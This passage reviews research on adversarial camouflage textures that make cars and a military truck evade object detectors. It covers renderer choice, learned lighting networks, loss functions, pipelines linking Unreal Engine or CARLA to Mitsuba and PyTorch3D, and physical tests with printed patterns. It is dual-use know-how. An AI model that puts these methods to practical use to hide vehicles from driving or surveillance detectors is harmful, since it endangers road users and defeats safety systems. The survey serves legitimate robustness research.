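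PyTorch3D, a library from Facebook's AI research group, softens the edges in the image too. Ravi, Reizenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating 3D Deep Learning with PyTorch3D*, describe how it blends several triangles in each pixel and lets each triangle's influence fade near its boundary. For a silhouette, the influence of a triangle at signed distance $d$ from the pixel is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d/\sigma}}$$

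where $d$ is negative inside the triangle and $\sigma$ sets the softness. The influence is 0.5 on the edge, 0.27 at a distance of $\sigma$ outside it and 0.73 at the same distance inside. Since the value never jumps, it always has a slope.

The approach comes from *Soft Rasterizer* (2019), in which, unlike in Neural Mesh Renderer, the gradient can also reach triangles hidden behind others. Ravi and colleagues blended only the $K$ nearest triangles per pixel (10 or 50 in their speed tests) and found that this did not harm 3D shape reconstruction. The disadvantage for an attacker is that softened outlines differ slightly from those in the images the detector will later receive. PyTorch3D also offers hard edges, which are enough if only the paint changes.

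Rasterisers are fast, but they solve only a small part of the rendering equation. Neural Mesh Renderer has one even background light of strength $l^a$ and one distant lamp of strength $l^d$, so the light on a face that points in direction $n$ is

$$s=l^a+l^d\,(n^d\cdot n)$$

where $n^d$ is the lamp's direction. With $l^a=0.3$, $l^d=0.7$ and a door turned 60 degrees away from the sun, $s$ is 0.65. If a tree stands between the door and the sun, the correct value is close to 0.3, but the renderer still uses 0.65 because it never checks what is in the way. The gradient for that door is then more than twice too large.

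PyTorch3D has better shading, including highlights on shiny surfaces, and users can add their own shading rules. Its built-in shading still ignores surrounding objects when it shades each point, so a rendered car has no tree shadow on its roof and no reflection of the street in its doors.

### Ray tracing in Mitsuba 3

Mitsuba 3 follows individual paths of light through the scene. The *Integrators* page of its documentation lists several methods for solving the equation and gives the example of a path tracer that follows each path to a depth of five. A path blocked by a tree on its way to the sun produces a shadow, and one that reaches the camera by way of the road and the door produces indirect light, so the user does not have to add either effect separately.

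| Renderer | Moving edges | Cast shadows | Reflections of other objects | Indirect light | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer | approximate gradient | no | no | no | inaccurate light |
| PyTorch3D, supplied shading | softened in the image | no | no | no | inaccurate light, slightly blurred outlines |
| Mitsuba 3, path tracer | needs special treatment | yes | yes | yes, up to a set depth | noise and long computation |

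The noise arises because the program estimates the integral from a random sample of paths. Halving the noise requires four times as many paths. Suppose the true average gradient for a texel is −0.08, as in the example above, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The estimate then has the wrong sign about 34% of the time. With 25 times as many paths, the standard deviation falls to 0.04 and the estimate has the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. Some wrong steps cancel over a long optimisation, but they waste rendering time.

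Simulating light that bounces several times is a well-known problem in reconstructing objects from photographs. *Shape, Light, and Material Decomposition from Images using Monte Carlo Rendering* reports that it requires so many samples that each optimisation step takes impractically long, so its method traces only light that comes directly from the source and adds steps to deal with the noise.

Differentiating a ray tracer can also take a lot of memory. Mitsuba 2, the previous version, could differentiate an entire rendering algorithm automatically, but automatic differentiation normally stores its intermediate results, and a long light path has many of them. *Path Replay Backpropagation* avoids most of that storage by generating each path again during the backward pass. In the example scene on its project page, the method gave gradients without systematic error and reached a better reconstruction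 than an older method in the same time. Objects that move or change shape still require extra care in a ray tracer, because an edge can abruptly block or uncover a light path, just as it can a pixel.

For an adversarial texture on a fixed car, the choice between a rasteriser and a ray tracer depends mostly on the lighting. A rasteriser is good enough for matt paint in open, even daylight. Under trees or between tall buildings, its gradient can be wrong by a factor of two or more, which justifies using the slower ray tracer.

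### Early attacks on shape and light

The first attacks of this kind, from 2017 and 2018, targeted image classifiers that are now old, and much of the work concerned shape and light. These attacks showed that an attacker could pass a model's error back through a renderer to a physical property of the scene.

Liu and colleagues changed the geometry and lighting of 3D objects. Their renderer assumes matt surfaces, distant light sources and no light bouncing between objects. It describes the light with 49 coefficients for each colour, which combine smooth patterns over the whole sky, so the attack cannot create a tiny, unnatural spotlight. They ignored the jumps at edges, reasoning that very small changes of shape do not change which surfaces are visible. They could then handle more than 100,000 variables, whereas OpenDR, an earlier differentiable renderer, ran out of memory above 3,500.

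Changing only the light made the classifier label a T-shirt "miniskirt" with 28% confidence. Moving points on the surface of a banana made it choose "slug" with 91% confidence. When optimised for five views, the lighting attacks succeeded in 64.2% of unseen views, but the shape attacks succeeded in only 3.6%. Both kinds transferred to four other classifiers, with success rates between 40.1% and 81.2%.

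Their one test with a real camera was of a defence. They trained a small classifier with 100 additional images under adversarial lighting and tested it on 500 photographs of oranges lit by a projector. It recognised 65.8% of them, compared with 40.4% when the added images had random lighting and 4.6% with no added images. The test was narrow, covering one kind of fruit in a laboratory, but the gain over random lighting suggests that using the gradient helped find lighting conditions that matter for real photographs.

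*MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used Neural Mesh Renderer to move the vertices of a mesh, the corners of its triangles, or to recolour its faces. With a fixed camera and light, the altered objects made two classifiers give a chosen label, out of a set of seven, in close to 100% of cases. People still named the objects correctly in 99.3% of trials. Success again depended on the viewpoints. Shapes optimised over 15 views got the chosen label in 79% of unseen views across a 15-degree range, but in 48% across a 60-degree range.

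Xiao and colleagues also tested whether an attack optimised in a simple renderer still works in a more realistic one. They rendered the altered shapes again in an early version of Mitsuba, using the same camera and light. The classifiers still gave a wrong label in about 60% of cases, but rarely the one the attacker had chosen. Xiao and colleagues had checked that the classifiers recognised the unaltered objects in Neural Mesh Renderer but reported no such check in Mitsuba, so the 60% may overstate the attack's success. They also tested only changes of shape this way, so the result is little evidence about textures.

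To do better, they estimated the camera position and lighting of a Mitsuba scene, optimised the shape under small random variations of both, and rendered it again. In one scene an airliner was classified as a "hammerhead", the label they wanted, and in another a detector missed a chair. These are single examples without a success rate, but they suggest that wrong assumptions about lighting cause some of the drop in attack success between renderers, and that an attacker can partly compensate by sampling a range of conditions.

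### Why pixel attacks rarely correspond to physical ones

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, compared attacks on pixels with attacks on the object's properties. They used a differentiable renderer to change the lighting, the material or the direction each point of the surface faces, and measured how often two classifiers then failed.

| What the attack changed | Success against AlexNet | Success against ResNet-34 |
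|---|---|---|
| Pixels of the image | 100.00% | 99.57% |
| Surface directions | 89.27% | 88.41% |
| Lighting | 29.61% | 14.16% |
| Material | 18.88% | 3.43% |
| All three physical properties | 94.42% | 94.85% |

Zeng and colleagues found that surface normals were the easiest physical property to attack, which they attributed to each normal affecting only a small part of the image. Adjusting a lamp changes hundreds of pixels together, so a change that helps the attack in one place may hinder it in another. Adversarial textures share the advantage of surface normals because each texel colours one small spot.

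They also took successful pixel attacks and searched for surface directions, lighting and material that would produce the same image. AlexNet kept the wrong label in only eight of 233 cases and returned to the correct one in most of the others. The search did not include changing the paint at every point, which they acknowledge could have reproduced the pixel attacks. That possibility is a good reason to expect textures to be the strongest physical attack, at least from a single view.

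Zeng and colleagues used Blender, an open-source 3D program, as a more realistic renderer without gradients. They slightly changed the object's colour, position and rotation and the lighting, rendered the scene again after each change, and estimated the gradient from the difference. By adjusting 14 values, they fooled AlexNet on 14 of 102 images and ResNet-34 on six. Attacks on the pixels fooled AlexNet on 99 images and ResNet-34 on all 102. The Blender attack was a separate one, in a paper that predates PyTorch3D, although Hull and colleagues describe it as a test of attacks made in PyTorch3D.

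The two experiments changed different properties, so the poor result does not show how much a differentiable renderer would have helped in Blender. The attack could adjust only 14 values, each affecting much of the image, so it may have had few ways to succeed even with exact gradients.

### What attackers have changed since

Of the papers that Hull and colleagues surveyed, 15 altered texture, seven geometry, five the object's position or pose, two illumination and one the sensor. Some papers altered more than one of these.

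Hull and colleagues argue that attacks most often target textures because the first adversarial attacks altered flat images. Textures are also mathematically easier to optimise, because their gradients need no treatment of edges and each texel acts locally. They are easier to change on a real object too. An attacker can repaint a bus but would have to rebuild the bodywork to change its shape, and for smaller objects the altered mesh must be free of gaps before it can be 3D printed.

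Hull and colleagues attribute the low count for illumination to a lack of tools that let a researcher control the light across a whole scene realistically. Pose may deserve more attention than five papers. Hull and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Alcorn and colleagues, in which one classifier failed in 97% of all possible poses of objects that it recognised in their usual position. A lorry on its side could mislead a model without any attacker. The one paper on sensors is about choosing camera angles to deceive face recognition, which has little to do with driving.

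### Why these renderers do not replace a driving simulator

Mitsuba 3 can model light in detail, but using it instead of Unreal Engine to build the whole street would be difficult, because a driving test also needs cars that move and turn their wheels, pedestrians who walk, and rain that falls and wets the road. A closed-loop test, where the driving system's actions change what it sees next, also requires simulating the vehicle's response to steering and braking. Phute and colleagues point out that neither Mitsuba nor PyTorch3D supports such simulation or complex weather, and that both often require specialist knowledge and manual work to set up a scene. In a report on the release of Mitsuba 3, Thacker (2022) likewise called it a research tool that takes some familiarity with Python even to install.

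Path tracing is also slow. An image of 1,280 by 720 pixels with 256 light paths per pixel requires about 236 million paths. An optimisation with 100 steps and 40 views per step would need about 940 billion, before counting the backward pass. Game engines render many frames a second by taking shortcuts that path tracers do not.

Researchers have therefore divided the work between two renderers. Phute and colleagues use Unreal Engine to draw the street and Mitsuba to obtain the gradient. An earlier compromise was to render only the car. For the FCA texture, published in 2022, Wang and colleagues used Neural Mesh Renderer to place a painted Audi e-tron in scenes from CARLA. The pattern could follow the curves of the bodywork, but Neural Mesh Renderer cannot cast the shadows of CARLA's trees and buildings onto the car.

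## Neural networks trained to imitate the simulator

Between 2022 and 2024, several groups tried to restore the simulator's lighting on the painted car while keeping the rendering differentiable. They rendered a vehicle in CARLA or Unreal Engine in many colours and places, then trained a neural network, or learned renderer, to predict those images. They then fixed the network and passed the detector's error back through it to the texture.

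### A fully painted car without the scene's light

This line of work starts with *FCA* (2021), in which Wang and colleagues covered the whole car with an adversarial texture but still rendered it with Neural Mesh Renderer. They optimised the texture against the detector YOLOv3, tested transfer to SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, and reported stronger results than earlier attacks in digital and physical tests.

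The texture did much worse when the engine rendered the car. In *ACTIVE*, Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023) put the published FCA texture on an Audi e-tron in Unreal Engine 4 and viewed it from many positions. YOLOv3 scored an mAP@50 of 0.769, compared with 0.907 for plain paint and 0.700 for a random pattern, so the optimised texture was a weaker attack than the random one. They attribute this to reflections from the car's metallic surface, which hid much of the pattern and which Neural Mesh Renderer cannot draw. They were promoting a rival method, but they used the texture from FCA's official code.

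### Learning what a scene does to a colour

Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA*, trained a network that takes a picture of the car in one plain colour, cut out from its background, and estimates how the scene changes the paint at each pixel. In the simplified form that they adopted a year later for ACTIVE, the predicted pixel is

$$\hat p_j=\hat s_j(r)\,c_j+\hat h_j(r)$$

where $r$ is the picture of the plain car, $c_j$ is the new paint colour at pixel $j$, and $\hat s_j$ and $\hat h_j$ are the network's two outputs. This is the shaded-paint formula $p=s\,x+h$ again, with the network estimating the light and the glare. Where the car has no paint, as on the windows, $\hat s_j$ should be close to zero and $\hat h_j$ supplies the original pixel.

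The original DTA network had two further maps, one to subtract from the colour and one to add to it before the multiplication. Suryanto and colleagues removed both for ACTIVE, and the test error did not change.

Suryanto and colleagues kept the new texture out of the network to prevent overfitting. This also stops the optimiser from finding inputs that the network handles badly, because the optimiser controls only $c_j$, which the formula multiplies by a fixed number.

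The network still has to estimate two unknowns, light and glare, from one picture. If a grey car with a paint value of 0.5 produces a pixel of 0.45, the light could be 0.9 with no glare, or 0.5 with a glare of 0.2. Neighbouring texels of 0.9 and 0.1 would have a contrast of 0.72 in the first case but only 0.40 in the second. Training helps because it includes the same view in several colours, so the network can learn which shapes and positions usually go with a highlight. For a new view, it has to estimate both values from the one picture.

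For DTA, Suryanto and colleagues used 75 randomly chosen places in a CARLA town for training and validation and 50 others for testing. The camera stood 5 metres from the car at a pitch of 15 degrees and took a picture every 45 degrees around it. They trained the network on flat colours only, so that no error could come from misplacing a pattern. The network can still colour a patterned car, because the formula treats each pixel separately.

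For ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues cut the training set from 50 colours to nine: black, white, grey, the three primary colours and the three mixtures of two primaries. This reduced training time from 20.4 hours to 3.7, with almost no loss of accuracy. On 50 random test colours, the structural similarity between the network's output and the engine's images (a score on which 1 means identical) fell from 0.986 to 0.985. This suggests that pixel colour in CARLA depends almost linearly on paint colour, since nine colours would be too few to fit a complicated curve.

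DTA was weaker at placing the pattern. It repeated one small square across the image and shifted, scaled and tilted it to match the camera's view of the car's main flat surface. The fit was reasonable on a door but poor on a bonnet or a curved wing.

Suryanto and colleagues optimised the DTA pattern on a Toyota Camry, tested its transfer to an Audi TT, and used a scale model of a Tesla Model 3 for the physical trial. They report that the painted vehicles evaded detectors in CARLA and that the attack outperformed earlier ones. When they rebuilt the attack for the Audi e-tron in their 2023 tests, YOLOv3's score was 0.333, compared with 0.700 for random colours, so optimisation contributed most of the effect.

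### Triplanar mapping

A texture made for one car's UV map does not fit another car. ACTIVE avoids the UV map by using triplanar mapping, which projects a repeating square onto an object from the side, above and front. It works out the position of the pattern for each pixel.

1. The engine supplies a depth image, which gives each pixel's distance from the camera. With the camera's position and direction, the program converts that distance into a point in the 3D world.
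2. It compares neighbouring points to find which way the surface faces.
3. It picks the projection that meets the surface most directly. A door gets the pattern from the side and a roof gets it from above.
4. It divides the point's other two coordinates by the size of the square and keeps the remainders, which give the position within the pattern.

If the square is 0.5 metres wide, a point on a door 2.3 metres along the car's direction and 0.7 metres up has remainders of 0.3 and 0.2 after division by 0.5, so it takes the colour 60% of the way across the square and 40% of the way up.

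The pattern can be applied to any vehicle with a depth image, so Suryanto and colleagues optimised one 64-by-64 square on five cars at once. However, the attacker cannot design the door and the bonnet separately. The pattern is also positioned in world coordinates rather than the car's own, so unlike real paint, it may start at a different point on the door when the car is parked elsewhere. Randomly shifting the pattern during optimisation makes the attack less sensitive to this.

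ACTIVE also changes DTA's loss. It lowers the highest score of any class among boxes that overlap the true one by more than half, whereas DTA lowers the detector's confidence in the target class, which can leave a box with another label. After rendering, ACTIVE randomly changes the image's brightness, contrast and scale.

In a test that removed these parts one by one, the mapping and the random changes mattered most. With DTA's loss and neither addition, YOLOv3 scored 0.605. Triplanar mapping alone lowered the score to 0.482, and adding the random changes lowered it to 0.247. Switching to the new loss lowered it by only another 0.02.

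The main test placed the e-tron at 50 random locations, with the camera 5 to 15 metres away. ACTIVE reduced YOLOv3's score to 0.195. The three detectors not used in the optimisation scored 0.336 (SSD), 0.417 (Faster R-CNN) and 0.451 (Mask R-CNN), compared with between 0.878 and 0.943 for plain paint.

A second test used 14,400 images of five other cars. The score of the newer YOLOv7 fell from 0.925 to 0.416, and that of the Pyramid Vision Transformer from 0.886 to 0.515. Deformable DETR's score fell from 0.838 to 0.147, but random colours alone lowered it to 0.478. These results are good evidence that the attack transfers to unseen cars in CARLA, though some detectors lose much of their accuracy with any garish pattern.

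### The RAUCA pipeline

*RAUCA* (Zhou, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) combined FCA's accurate texture placement with DTA's learned lighting. It also varied the weather during optimisation, which the earlier methods had not done.

Each step starts with a CARLA frame of a white e-tron. A mask from the simulator separates the car, $X_{ref}$, from the background, $B$. Two components then work on the car. Neural Mesh Renderer, which needs no training despite its name, takes the mesh, the trial texture and the camera pose and draws the painted car, $X_{nr}$, without the scene's light. The environment feature extractor, a neural network, takes the picture of the white car and outputs a map to multiply by, $F_1$, and a map to add, $F_2$. The image for the detector is

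$$I=F_1\cdot X_{nr}+F_2+B$$

with every operation done pixel by pixel. If the white door is dim because it stands in shade, $F_1$ should be small there, and the painted door comes out dim as well.

Zhou and colleagues trained the extractor first, on 69,120 CARLA images of the car in nine colours and 16 weather conditions, which combined four heights of the sun with four densities of fog. At each step, the program compares the predicted car with the engine's version in the same colour and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It multiplies the error by the ratio of the image's area to the car's, so distant views count as much as close ones. For example, a car that fills 2% of the frame gets a factor of 50. With this weighting, the average colour error on the car fell from 6.76 to 5.23 at 20 metres and from 7.22 to 6.50 at 5 metres.

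The second stage keeps the extractor fixed and optimises the texture against YOLOv3 on 40,960 images. YOLOv3 gives each box a class confidence and an objectness score, its estimate that the box contains any object at all. The attack loss multiplies both by the overlap with the true box and takes the highest product:

$$L_{atk}=-\log\Big(1-\max_b\,\text{IoU}_b\cdot\text{conf}_b\cdot\text{obj}_b\Big)$$

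A box with an overlap of 0.8 and two scores of 0.9 has a product of 0.648 and a loss of 1.04. If the texture lowers one of those scores, the car confidence, to 0.3, the product falls to 0.216 and the loss to 0.24. Only the highest-scoring box gets a gradient, so once the texture has suppressed it, another box becomes the target.

The total loss adds a small penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels:

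$$L=L_{atk}+0.0001\sum_{(a,b)}(x_a-x_b)^2$$

where the sum runs over all pairs of pixels $a$ and $b$ that touch side by side or one above the other in the picture of the rendered car, and $x_a$ and $x_b$ are their values. Zhou and colleagues included the penalty to make the texture look smooth to people, but it also strengthened the attack. YOLOv3 scored 0.343 without it and 0.304 with it. A plausible reason is that fine detail blurs away at a distance, so an optimiser that spends its effort there gains little.

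### How much the weather training contributed

The comparison that matters most for RAUCA varies the renderer and the weather separately. These are YOLOv3's mAP@50 scores for the four resulting textures, so lower means a stronger attack:

| Renderer used to optimise the texture | Default weather only | 16 weather conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Mesh Renderer alone | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| With the environment feature extractor | 0.42 | 0.30 |

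Varied weather helped only when the renderer could show it on the car. Without the extractor, a foggy frame shows a clear car on a foggy street, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that this false contrast steers the optimisation in the wrong direction. They don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the loss of 0.04 in the first row could be due to chance. The gains in the second row and from row to row are larger, and they agree with the light model's predictions.

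The main test used 7,593 images at new locations under the same 16 conditions. YOLOv3 scored 0.304 for RAUCA, 0.439 for ACTIVE, 0.507 for DTA, 0.555 for FCA, 0.623 for random colours and 0.70 for plain paint. RAUCA also lowered the score most on each of the other five detectors, although on YOLOX it barely beat ACTIVE (0.611 against 0.625). The test favours RAUCA, since the rival textures were optimised without this weather.

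Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a second test in 16 conditions that their optimisation had not included, among them rainy nights and a dust storm. They write that the texture worked better there than in the training weather. It did so by small margins on the five transfer detectors, but YOLOv3's score rose from 0.304 to 0.369. Plain paint also scored higher in the new conditions (0.814 on YOLOv3), probably because the training weather included dense fog and a lot of darkness. Relative to benign detection, the attack held up well in both tests.

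### Optimising the UV map directly

RAUCA, like FCA, still optimised the texture as small grids of colour, one for each triangle of the mesh. Neural Mesh Renderer copies colours from a UV map into these grids before drawing, but the original program could not send gradients back to the map. Both methods therefore had to stretch and reshape the optimised grids into a flat texture afterwards, and this conversion weakened the attack.

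In *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) wrote the missing backward step for a version called RAUCA-E2E, which exposed a second fault. Each grid point blends only its four nearest texels, and the remaining texels have no effect. If a triangle covers 1,000 texels and its grid has 64 points, at most 256 texels get a gradient, and the other 744 or more keep their random starting colours. Published pictures of such a texture show large areas of noise.

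The fix reverses the copying by going through the texels one by one and sharing each texel's colour among the eight nearest grid points, so every texel contributes. This lowered the average score over the same six detectors from 0.091 to 0.082. The environment feature extractor had lowered it much more, from 0.201 to 0.091. Direct optimisation looks more useful for control than for the lower score, since an attacker can apply limits such as smoothness to the flat texture itself.

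The new training images contributed more. The average score was 0.233 with a single weather condition, 0.17 with the original 16 and 0.082 with an improved set. The improved set added more varied sunlight and random camera positions, and replaced car paint with a matt sticker material. The test car had the same sticker material, so part of the gain from the improved set may come from matching the test.

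In weather that the optimisation had not covered, RAUCA-E2E averaged 0.084 over the six detectors, compared with 0.230 for ACTIVE and 0.729 for plain paint. The published ACTIVE texture scored 0.176 on YOLOv3 in this test, down from 0.594 in the first RAUCA paper, where the same group had also used weather new to their optimisation. The score for plain paint fell less, from 0.814 to 0.591. The most likely causes are the sticker material and the new camera angles. A matt surface has little glare to hide a pattern, which would also explain why Neural Mesh Renderer alone did so much better in the second paper. Scores from different papers on learned renderers are not comparable, even when the texture, the car model and the detector are the same.

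### TACO and the move to Unreal Engine 5

Dimitriu, Michaletzky and Remeli (2024), in *TACO*, attacked YOLOv8 with a military truck rendered in Unreal Engine 5. They painted only the bodywork and tarpaulin, not the wheels, bumper or exhaust. A differentiable renderer draws the painted parts, and their neural rendering network makes the drawing photorealistic using a depth map and a picture of the truck in grey.

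ACTIVE used a grey picture before they did, and RAUCA used a picture of the white car. They present the grey picture as an innovation, saying incorrectly that RAUCA took its information about the scene from the background.

TACO differs mainly in passing the painted texture through its network, which can therefore learn effects that a multiplication and an addition cannot express, such as blur across neighbouring pixels. But the network has to handle every pattern the optimiser tries, including patterns unlike any in its training data. To prepare it, Dimitriu and colleagues used 4,000 textures, half of them random noise, and trained on 3,250. They report a structural similarity of 0.9989. Their training loss compares whole frames whose background comes from the reference image, and if the similarity score is calculated the same way, the identical background inflates it.

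They tested the texture on 8,000 images from eight truck positions, counting "car" and "truck" as one class.

| Detector | Plain truck | Random colours | TACO |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 (used in the optimisation) | 0.730 | 0.671 | 0.010 |
| YOLOv3, updated version | 0.722 | 0.721 | 0.049 |
| YOLOv5, updated version | 0.613 | 0.554 | 0.138 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.838 | 0.820 | 0.316 |
| FCOS | 0.636 | 0.595 | 0.241 |
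| DETR | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.260 |

The random colours did little harm here, so nearly all of the drop comes from the optimisation. For FCOS, however, the score overstates how well the truck disappeared, because the detector still found it in 55% of the images, down from 75%. Dimitriu and colleagues also found that YOLOv8 detected nonexistent objects around the truck.

Another reason for caution about the near-zero result for YOLOv8 is that Dimitriu and colleagues may have tested the texture on the same images they used to optimise it. They assign 17,000 images to training and 8,000 to testing, but then state that they optimised the texture on "the 8000 unseen samples". If those were the test images, the score is weak evidence of how the texture performs in new scenes. They also do not say whether Unreal Engine or their network rendered the final texture for the test.

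### Where the imitation breaks down

A texture can exploit errors in a learned renderer, so the choice of renderer for the test images matters. For ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues measured YOLOv3's score on each texture twice, first in the images used to optimise the texture and then in images rendered by Unreal Engine 4.

| Texture | How the optimisation drew the car | Score in those images | Score in Unreal Engine 4 |
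|---|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | | | 0.996 |
| FCA | Neural Mesh Renderer, no scene light | 0.521 | 0.923 |
| DTA | learned light, flat projection | 0.169 | 0.420 |
| ACTIVE | learned light, triplanar mapping | 0.013 | 0.073 |

All three attacks were weaker in the engine. FCA lost almost all its strength and ACTIVE very little, as one would expect if better lighting and better placement both help. The attacks also use different loss functions, so the two effects cannot be separated from this table. The results do show that a score from a learned renderer is at best an upper bound on an attack's strength in the simulator, and that finding the gap requires rendering the attack again in the engine.

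A learned renderer also makes errors that the optimiser cannot detect. Xu and colleagues used a surrogate gradient but still gave the detector the engine's own image, whereas a learned renderer supplies both the image and the gradient. If the network renders the glare on a bonnet incorrectly, every step of the optimisation repeats that mistake.

Conditions outside the training set are a further weakness, which tests in new weather only partly examine. The engine draws the rain in these tests, so they show that a finished texture still works in rain, but not that the network could have drawn a car in rain correctly. An attacker would need that ability to optimise a texture for rain. The training views can also be narrow. ACTIVE's network learned from cameras at 5 metres and one pitch, while the tests went out to 15 metres. Each view used in the optimisation also needs its own picture of the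 plain car, so the engine has to render every camera position and every fog density in advance.

Some effects are missing no matter how long the network trains. All these methods paste the repainted car back into a frame that the engine rendered with the plain car, so the new paint never changes the reflection in a puddle beside the wheel. This is probably a minor fault for a parked car in dry weather.

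Each new object requires new training, which Zhou and colleagues reduced by pre-training their extractor on simple solids, three cars and a basic boat. They also reused its output for several colours at once, which shortened one pass through the data from 120 minutes to 9. After pre-training, the number of passes needed for a new object depended on how closely it resembled the pre-training objects.

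| New object | Passes from scratch | Passes after pre-training | Average score, plain | Average score, RAUCA-E2E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audi A2 | 26 | 5 | 0.701 | 0.111 |
| Nissan Patrol | 51 | 10 | 0.622 | 0.188 |
| Detailed boat | 44 | 8 | 0.858 | 0.145 |
| Aeroplane | 132 | 24 | 0.949 | 0.155 |

Retraining is therefore practical for an attacker with one target. It is more work for a tester comparing many objects and materials, because each one requires new images from the engine and a check that the network still renders it correctly.

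Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, did not train a network to imitate the simulator. They argue that methods like RAUCA ignore how one part of a car shades another because they add light to a finished 2D image. This is overstated, since the image of the plain car already contains those shadows and the network can copy them. They instead render the car in PyTorch3D with adjustable lights and surface materials, and need only a few background photographs. But they choose the lights themselves, so the light on the car may not match the street behind it, and PyTorch3D's built-in shading omits the shadows that the learned renderers reproduced.

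## Connecting Unreal Engine to a differentiable renderer

In 2025, two groups worked on this mismatch between car and street without training a network to imitate the simulator. Both ran a game engine alongside a differentiable renderer. One merged the two programs' images, and the other passed positions, gradients and textures between the programs.

### Merging two images with a mask

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, merged the images. In their method, PAV-Camou, CARLA draws the street and the parts of the car that carry no pattern. PyTorch3D draws the patterned panels from the same camera position. The detector receives

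$$I=P\cdot E(I_d)+(1-P)\cdot I_p$$

where $I_p$ is CARLA's image, $I_d$ is PyTorch3D's, and the mask $P$ is 1 on patterned pixels and 0 elsewhere. $E$ stands for random changes of brightness, contrast and similar properties, which they included for EoT. Only the first term depends on the texture, so the gradient never has to pass through CARLA, and CARLA can render all its frames in advance.

To make the mask, they rendered the car in PyTorch3D with a texture of just two greys, one for the patterned panels and one for the rest. A brightness threshold between the greys then separates the two areas. They used only ambient light, because a lamp would create highlights that could make the darker grey as bright as the lighter one. To align the two images, they scaled the camera coordinates by 0.345 and shifted the car slightly.

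They also adjusted the car's UV map by hand in Maya, a 3D modelling program, so that someone could print the pattern on flat sheets and stick it to the bodywork. Starting from the centre of each surface, they moved the neighbouring points until the program showed as little stretching and compression as possible. Some distortion always remains because a curved panel cannot lie flat.

Pairing CARLA with PyTorch3D gives the detector a realistic street scene, so the optimiser does not adapt the pattern to crude surroundings. But PyTorch3D still lights the pattern, so a tree's shadow that covers the whole car in CARLA stops at the edge of the patterned door.

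Liu and colleagues optimised the pattern on 6,336 images of a Chevrolet Impala in eight CARLA towns. They left out camera angles steeper than 45 degrees because detection of the plain car was already poor there. The detector they checked classified the car as a mobile phone when it was seen from directly above. On 704 images from other locations, the pattern reduced Faster R-CNN's score from 87.4% to 9.1%, while random colours reduced it only to 75.4%. Because CARLA had rendered the car in its original paint, these test images were apparently composites too, so the result does not show how well the pattern works when CARLA renders it.

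They then printed the pattern, stuck it to a 1:20 model car on a turntable, and filmed the car with a fixed camera. The table shows the percentage of frames in which each detector still found the car.

| Detector | Original paint | Random colours | FCA | PAV-Camou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (used in the optimisation) | 81.8 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 9.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 62.5 | 44.3 | 28.4 | 1.1 |
| SSD | 84.1 | 95.5 | 87.5 | 70.5 |
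| DETR | 80.7 | 69.3 | 54.5 | 20.5 |
| DINO | 58.0 | 45.5 | 5.7 | 12.5 |
| DDQ | 78.4 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 14.8 |

Liu and colleagues describe their results as the lowest of all the methods they tested, but FCA did better on DINO. All the percentages are multiples of 1/88, so each probably comes from 88 frames, and the difference on DINO would then be six frames. The comparison also favours their own method, PAV-Camou, because it produces a flat sheet for printing, whereas they had to cut the FCA pattern out of printed renderings.

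The pattern was less effective on the toy car when it was optimised with PyTorch3D alone, without CARLA. This is direct evidence that a realistic background helps, though only for one toy car on a turntable. Leaving out the UV adjustment also weakened the pattern.

### The UNDREAM loop

*UnDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects the programs more closely by putting the updated texture back into Unreal Engine 5 after every step, so that the engine's own lighting affects it.

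1. The researcher builds a Level Sequence, which is Unreal's tool for filming a scene. Keyframes set the position and direction of the camera and the object at the start, at the end and wherever the movement changes. Unreal fills in the frames between them.
2. A script reads the keyframes, calculates the positions in between and converts them to Mitsuba's conventions.
3. For each frame, the script writes a Mitsuba scene file that puts the object and camera in the same relative position as in Unreal and adds the current texture.
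4. Unreal renders the sequence with that texture on the object, and the detector processes the images.
5. The program compares the detector's output with the outcome the attacker wants, and computes how the loss depends on each pixel.
6. Mitsuba carries this gradient from the pixels back to the texels, and the optimiser updates the texture.
7. The program loads the new texture into Unreal, and the loop returns to step 4.

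Each texture update requires rendering the sequence again, which takes longer when the surroundings are more complex. Researchers can switch to a different attack algorithm by replacing the one line of code that updates the texture.

The method works on curved objects as well as flat ones, because Mitsuba uses the object's own mesh and UV map. On very large objects such as cars, Unreal can repeat the texture to cover the surface, but this has the same drawback as ACTIVE's repeating square.

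The script and the engine both calculate positions between keyframes, and their results have to agree. Phute and colleagues describe the two calculations as similar. If the camera moves 10 metres sideways between two keyframes at a steady speed, it covers 2.5 metres in the first quarter of the time. If it starts and stops gently, it may cover only 1.6 metres. With a 90-degree field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide, that difference shifts a car 20 metres away by about 30 pixels.

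To help catch such errors, the script can also render the object in plain white in Mitsuba. Comparing its outline with the engine's frame shows whether the positions match, but not whether the lighting does.

### Converting one point

The two programs describe positions differently. Unreal's third coordinate is height, while Mitsuba's second coordinate is. Unreal also uses a left-handed system and Mitsuba a right-handed one, which means that their axes are mirror images of each other. Swapping the second and third coordinates corrects both differences:

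$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}100\\200\\50\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}100\\50\\200\end{pmatrix}$$

The point is 50 units above the ground in both systems. The matrix has a determinant of −1, so it changes handedness. The same swap turns a camera facing along Unreal's Y axis into one facing along Mitsuba's Z axis, as required by the conventions that Phute and colleagues list.

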